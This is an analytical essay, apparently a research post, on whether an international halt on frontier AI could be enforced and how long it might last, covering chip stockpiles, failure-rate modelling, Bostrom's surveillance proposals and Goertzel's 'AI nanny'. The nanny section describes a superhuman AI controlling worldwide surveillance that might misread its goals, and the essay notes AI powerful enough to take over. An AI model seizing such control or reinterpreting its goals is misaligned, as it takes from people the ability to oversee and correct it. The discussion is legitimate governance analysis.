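If factories supply AI chips only to monitored buildings, hidden stockpiles can't grow, and they shrink as chips fail. Meta reported that during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9 percent of its chips a year. At that rate, a stockpile would keep 62 percent of its chips after five years and 39 percent after ten.

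Wear of this kind is too slow to offset current progress in methods. A stockpile that loses 9 percent of its chips a year can still train better models every year if efficiency improves by more than about 10 percent a year. The owners could also repair some faults, or leave spare chips switched off until they needed them. Wear strongly protects a halt only if research has almost stopped or old chips start failing together for a common reason. The second is quite likely in a halt that lasts decades, since cables, cooling systems and power supplies wear out too.

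Controlling the factories matters more than how quickly chips wear out, because it limits how large the stockpile can get. Gaming cards depend on the same Taiwanese manufacturer as data-centre chips, so a treaty could restrict sales of the cards too. Gamers would dislike this, but it would be much easier than searching their homes. An enforcer who acts before other countries build such factories needs the cooperation of only a few companies.

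The five largest owners hold a growing share of the world's chips, which makes most chips easier to find but helps a halt less than it seems to. Everybody else's share fell only from 37 to 29 percent in a little under two years. If the world's total tripled over that period, the amount outside those five companies would still have more than doubled.

### An early halt and a late one

A halt that began at the end of 2026 would have most of these protections. A few companies employ most of the leading researchers, so closing their projects would greatly slow the improvement of methods. Few factories make the chips, hidden stockpiles would begin to shrink, and home computers are nowhere near able to train a leading model. The weakest point would be the published models, several of which were trained with four to six times the compute that MIRI's cap allows. Nobody could recall them, but they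 don't appear able to start an intelligence explosion on a few chips.

Waiting ten years would use up most of this margin. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now would then need about 1.7 × 10²¹, and one of today's gaming cards could train it in around six months. At the slower rate that Gundlach and colleagues calculated, it would need 6 × 10²², and sixteen H100s could train it in three months. A ban on research would still slow further progress, but the methods to build the dangerous model would already exist.

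Letting people run published models would also be less safe by then, because those models might be able to do AI research themselves. There would be many more chips in the world, and probably more factories. China is already trying to make its own AI chips and has a strong reason to continue while America restricts exports. Two of the replies would still mostly hold. Chips would still wear out, though the stock would be larger and newer, and some methods would still need large training runs to be useful.

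This is another reason why enhanced people would make poor first enforcers. If nobody had stopped AI before the earliest of them turned twenty, in 2047, they would face two more decades of better methods, cheaper chips and published models. They would do much better to inherit a halt that had already slowed the research. But they would take about thirty years to arrive, and a fixed cap of 10²⁴ operations would block a model that takes 10²⁶ to train today for that long only if efficiency improved by less than 17 percent a year.

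## How long a halt could last

A halt has to last for as long as AI remains dangerous. Even one that works at first can fail later, as inspectors retire, governments change and people forget why they were afraid.

Let h be the chance that the halt fails in any one year, given that it has lasted until then. If h never changes, the chance of lasting T years is

(1 − h)ᵀ

A halt with a 1 percent chance of ending each year has about a 61 percent chance of lasting fifty years. If the yearly chance of ending is 5 percent, that falls to about 8 percent.

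| Yearly chance of failure (h) | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 86% | 78% | 37% |
| 1% | 82% | 74% | 61% | 13% |
| 2% | 67% | 55% | 36% | 2% |
| 5% | 36% | 21% | 8% | under 0.01% |

Failure here means a breach that nobody repairs in time, such as a major country leaving the halt for good or a secret project finishing its work. An illegal data centre that inspectors find and close doesn't count. For the halt to have a 90 percent chance of lasting fifty years, the yearly chance of failure, h, has to be about 0.2 percent, or an average of one failure every 475 years.

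Nobody knows what h would be, because no halt of this kind has ever existed. Nuclear weapons are the nearest comparison, but estimates based on them vary widely depending on what counts as a failure. No country has used one in war since 1945, but that record can't rule out a yearly risk just under 3.6 percent, because even at 3.6 percent there would be a 5 percent chance of going 81 years without a nuclear attack.

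How often a new country has built the bomb may be more relevant to a halt, since a single new AI project could cause a disaster. Eight of today's nine nuclear powers followed the United States, about one every ten years, or a yearly risk of roughly 10 percent. This comparison is too harsh, because the first nuclear powers kept their own bombs and nobody enforced a worldwide ban. But a halt on AI would need a yearly risk ten times lower just to reach the 1 percent row of the table.

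### Why the risk changes over time

The people running a long halt would have to be replaced. An American president can normally serve at most eight years, so a fifty-year halt would need the support of at least seven presidents. If each has a 95 percent chance of keeping it going, the chance that all seven do is about 70 percent. China's leaders would have to keep supporting it too. Enhanced people would also grow old. If each worked from 25 to 65, a halt of two centuries would take five generations of them, and each generation would decide whether it still wanted the halt.

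A successful halt could lose public support over time, because people born after it began would see its cost but not the disasters it prevented. Parents who have never met a child with measles are more likely to skip the vaccine, and voters who have never seen a dangerous AI might likewise wonder why they are paying for thousands of inspectors.

A long quiet period is evidence that the system maintaining the halt works. Suppose that h, the chance that the halt fails in any given year, is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent at the start. If the halt lasts fifty years, the probability that h is 1 percent rises to 89 percent. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the system is unnecessary. A quiet period can also be the result of luck. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), mentions that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis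 at between one in three and one in two, although some scholars think the risk was always very low.

Enhancement itself could raise h, because once it is widely available, as tsvibt wants, the people hiding projects will be enhanced as well as the inspectors. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) warns more broadly, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, that augmenting human intelligence might help against a rogue superintelligence but could also create new opportunities for misuse.

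Yudkowsky once proposed a "Moore's Law for Mad Science", named after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling. According to *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months under this law. The law is a joke, but such a trend would matter quickly. If the minimum were 160 today, about one person in 30,000 could destroy the world. After thirty years it would be 140, and about one in 260 could. Enhancement would also help people reach the minimum. Raising everybody's IQ by 50 points would put as many people above it as 75 years of the law.

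Building a dangerous AI takes chips and money as well as IQ, but the computing needed for a given model has been falling too. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan quotes Yudkowsky's earlier, gloomier view that without magical powers or "an utterly unshakeable regime" no law could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. Yudkowsky now campaigns for a halt, which fits how leading models have so far turned out to need enormous data centres.

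If h starts at 1 percent and grows by a tenth of itself each year, the halt has a 56 percent chance of lasting twenty years and an 18 percent chance of lasting thirty. If h stayed at 1 percent, those chances would be 82 percent and 74 percent. A halt that is quite safe at first can therefore be likely to fail within a generation if nobody improves it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's paper is about what it would take to survive dangerous inventions in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

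His example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Even if governments banned nuclear physics and confiscated glass, students would guess the secret and pieces of glass would remain everywhere. We escaped this situation only because bombs happen to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In 1933, nobody knew that bombs would need these materials.

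Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people and governments have a wide range of motives, so that a few of them would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

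He considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world. Giving up technology altogether would be close to impossible, and he thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Abandoning a few especially dangerous lines of research, as a halt on AI would do, is more sensible. Changing people's motives would help only a little when a technology lets one person do the damage. He roughly estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from such technologies by just 5 or 10 percent, because those who remained could still be more than enough.

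That leaves preventive policing, which would stop individuals before they acted, and global governance, which would stop states. Both may be necessary. A world government couldn't prevent a secret project in a basement without good policing, and good policing in one country couldn't stop a project run by another country's government.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is a good reply for bombs and plagues but a weak one for AI, because someone who builds a dangerous AI may sincerely expect it to cure cancer. The police would have to stop well-meaning people who are wrong as well as the very few who are malicious. The essay also questions whether we must assume that technology will keep developing. Anyone who believes in a lasting halt would have to share that doubt, at least about AI.

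The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and points to the dangers of relying too much on governance. Even if he is right about technology in general, AI could be an exception. The dangers of relying on governance matter here either way, because a halt would depend on it more than almost anything else governments do.

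### Watching everyone

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer to explain, send a drone or call the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Encryption would not prevent monitoring, because the cameras would record whatever people typed.

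Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year, watching everyone in the world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion. That is less than 1 percent of GDP when adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, but about 1.2 percent at market exchange rates. Either way, the world could afford it if people were frightened enough, and Bostrom thinks that at that price the savings from lower crime would plausibly exceed the cost.

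The main objection, which Bostrom himself raises, is that such a system would help a tyrant. Surveillance could protect a despotic government from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everybody else. People who knew they were always being recorded might become bland and cautious. Even a government that built the system only for emergencies, intending to leave it switched off otherwise, would have built "turnkey totalitarianism" for its successors. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can look at the recordings, but admits it's unclear how well this would work in practice.

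Errors would also hurt innocent people. Bostrom imagines governments locking up anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city, which could mean 99 innocent prisoners for each real plotter. He thinks the public would probably accept a ratio like that after a few great cities had been destroyed. But the first AI disaster could also be the last, so the public might get no such warning. Until then, most people would see a government imprisoning programmers for something that had never hurt anybody.

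He claims that the possibility of a black ball counts in favour of surveillance, in proportion to how likely the hypothesis is. He does not say whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh these drawbacks.

He also warns against waiting until the danger is obvious. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. The world has also spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons and failed for decades to agree to get rid of them, although everyone accepted the threat was real.

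A halt on AI wouldn't need freedom tags at the start. As long as a dangerous project takes thousands of chips, inspectors can watch buildings instead of people. But Scher and colleagues expect that without limits on research, any inspection system that isn't "draconian" would last only a few years. After that, inspectors would need something like Bostrom's panopticon or a very good way of policing ideas. So how much liberty people would lose under a halt depends a lot on how long it has to last.

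### A single power at the top

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom describes a world order that could in principle keep h very low. A singleton is a single decision-making power at the highest level that can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. It needn't interfere in everything, and many independent groups with different goals could live under it. An agreement between the United States and China would not be a singleton, because either country could leave.

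Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" once surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. The halt would then be most likely to fail in its early years, before the singleton had found every hidden project and dealt with every rival. If h, the yearly chance that the halt ends, started at 5 percent and fell by a tenth of its value each year, the halt would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting forever. If h stayed at 5 percent, the halt would have only an 8 percent chance of lasting fifty years. Any constant risk, however small, would eventually end the halt, so h must keep falling towards zero for the halt to last forever.

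But a lasting singleton doesn't guarantee a lasting halt. Its leaders could decide to build a superintelligent machine themselves, and nobody could stop them. More power would make the regime less likely to fall, but it wouldn't necessarily make the leaders less likely to change their minds. With no competitors, they could take as long as they liked to build the machine, though a foolish or selfish leader might not use the time well.

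The stability also makes a bad singleton frightening. When a country adopts a ruinous policy today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to places that are better run. A singleton would have no neighbours, so none of this could happen. Enhanced people who seized power could rule in the same way, and the better they were at preventing revolts, the longer their mistakes would last.

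### A machine as the watcher

Human beings can't watch everyone. Following one person through sixteen waking hours takes two eight-hour shifts. Even if each officer could watch twenty screens at once, about 800 million people, or one in ten, would have to be officers. Enhanced officers might manage more screens, but there would be far fewer of them.

Software that picks out suspicious behaviour makes the job possible. If it wrongly flags each person once every ten years, there will be about 2.2 million false alarms a day. An officer who spends fifteen minutes on each can deal with 32 in a shift, so about 70,000 officers on duty each day would be enough. Today's AI might do this reasonably well for physical acts, such as assembling a rack of chips. It would have much more trouble telling whether a page of mathematics is a harmless puzzle or a new training method. To judge this reliably, a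 machine would have to understand AI research about as well as the people it was watching, and the halt is supposed to prevent machines that good at AI research.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepted this and proposed building the machine anyway. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, connected to worldwide surveillance and in command of a huge number of robots. Its goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work, helping to abolish disease and scarcity, and avoiding anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would be strongly inhibited from changing those goals or quickly making itself more intelligent. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, and by then humanity should have worked out what kind of future it wanted.

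In his 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel describes an AI that could either delay the singularity or prevent it forever. He presents this as one way humanity might deliberately stop short of superintelligence, a possibility Chalmers had raised. His case starts from the belief that nobody can halt technology in general, that technology lets people do more and more damage with less intelligence and money, and that humans are increasingly unable to monitor it. He also thinks a permanent ban would be undesirable.

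Enhanced people are the obvious alternative to a machine nanny, since they might be able to monitor technology where ordinary humans can't. But a machine wouldn't retire, lose interest after fifty uneventful years or have children who disagreed with it, so using one would remove several causes of a rising h.

Somebody would first have to build a nanny AI safely. *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry, reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's argument that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel finds it implausible that the nanny would be the harder of the two. An AI that repeatedly redesigns itself has to keep its goals through every change, whereas the nanny would stay roughly as it was. That removes one hard problem, but the designers would still have to give the nanny the right goals on the first attempt, and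 Goertzel admits that it might misinterpret them. As a safeguard, he would also give it the goal of keeping an open mind about whether it has misunderstood, but he concedes that it could misinterpret that goal too.

When asked how the nanny would notice someone building a rival, Goertzel compares the nanny to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. This is a good answer, but the comparison is also worrying for the people being supervised, because chimpanzees have not done very well under human supervision.

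An AI nanny would stop machine intelligence from growing further, but only after people had built a machine more intelligent than themselves and given it control of the world. Anyone who wants a halt because alignment is unsolved is trying to avoid exactly that. An AI nanny makes more sense for someone who thinks a fixed, mildly superhuman AI would be fairly safe and fears only what might come after it.

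The nanny's appeal also depends on how much time humanity needs. Suppose the nanny has a 20 percent chance of going wrong at the start and a 0.1 percent chance of failing in each later year, while a human-run halt has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. Over 200 years, the nanny has a 66 percent chance of success, compared with 13 percent for the human-run halt. Over 20 years, the chances are 78 percent for the nanny and 82 percent for the human-run halt. The risk of building the nanny is worth taking only if the halt has to last a long time.

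### Permanent halts and delays

Most people who campaign for a halt don't want it to last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that alignment doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable to them, and they want a large number of enhanced researchers to have years or decades to work on it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who also wants to stop the race to AGI, would allow more powerful systems later, but only once people know how to build and govern them safely and humanity as a whole deliberately chooses to build them (*Keep the Future Human*, 2025).

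The AI Futures Project wants a shorter delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, and that they propose delaying it until 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes that period as a cautious decade in which the United States and China, under a verified deal, solve alignment, spread power widely and keep the process reversible. The delay would last thirteen years from the start of 2027. The agreement would have an 88 percent chance of lasting that long if its risk of collapse were 1 percent a year, and a 51 percent chance if the risk were 5 percent a year.

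The draft treaty has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades" and suggest several conditions for lifting it. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over many years, and there would have to be an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligent machine. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a single, cautious, internationally monitored project. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or concentration of power.

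They doubt that a few years would be enough, even with AI doing much of the alignment research. Early AGI systems might be unable to solve the hardest problems, and more capable ones might be too dangerous to use. Researchers would also get only one chance to test whether their methods still worked on an AI powerful enough to take over.

This last problem makes the first condition weaker than it looks. During the halt, researchers could experiment only on existing models and new ones below the training cap. Even an excellent thirty-year record would cover only machines too weak to be dangerous. The consensus would therefore have to rest on theory as well as experience, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want people who can tell a correct theory from one that merely feels right.

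A halt that lasts until experts agree would also become permanent if they never did, even if nobody had chosen that. The pressure to end it would grow as people aged. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that it's often best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly. A long halt would need the support of many people who think this way.

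A halt is much more likely to succeed if it has a time limit. With a constant 1 percent risk of failure each year, a permanent halt is certain to fail eventually, while a twenty-year halt has an 82 percent chance of success. Even with a 5 percent annual risk, a twenty-year halt has a 36 percent chance.

But twenty years is long enough only if the enhanced researchers are already adults when the halt begins. If enhancement is still being researched at that point, ordinary people must first maintain the halt for about thirty years, making fifty in total. If h is 2 percent throughout, the halt has a 36 percent chance of lasting. The chance rises to 49 percent if enhanced people reduce h to 0.5 percent for the last twenty years. It rises by the same amount if ordinary people instead reduce h to 1 percent for the first thirty years and it returns to 2 percent afterwards. Governments could begin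 working on that earlier reduction now.

Those who run the halt also have to decide when a solution is good enough. Suppose researchers would have a 60 percent chance of being right about alignment after twenty years and a 90 percent chance after forty. If h is 1 percent, waiting forty years instead of twenty raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 49 to 60 percent. If h is 5 percent, waiting lowers it from about 22 to 12 percent, because the halt will probably collapse first. A government that could barely hold the halt together would have good reason to let the researchers build their machine after twenty years, despite a 40 percent chance that they were wrong.
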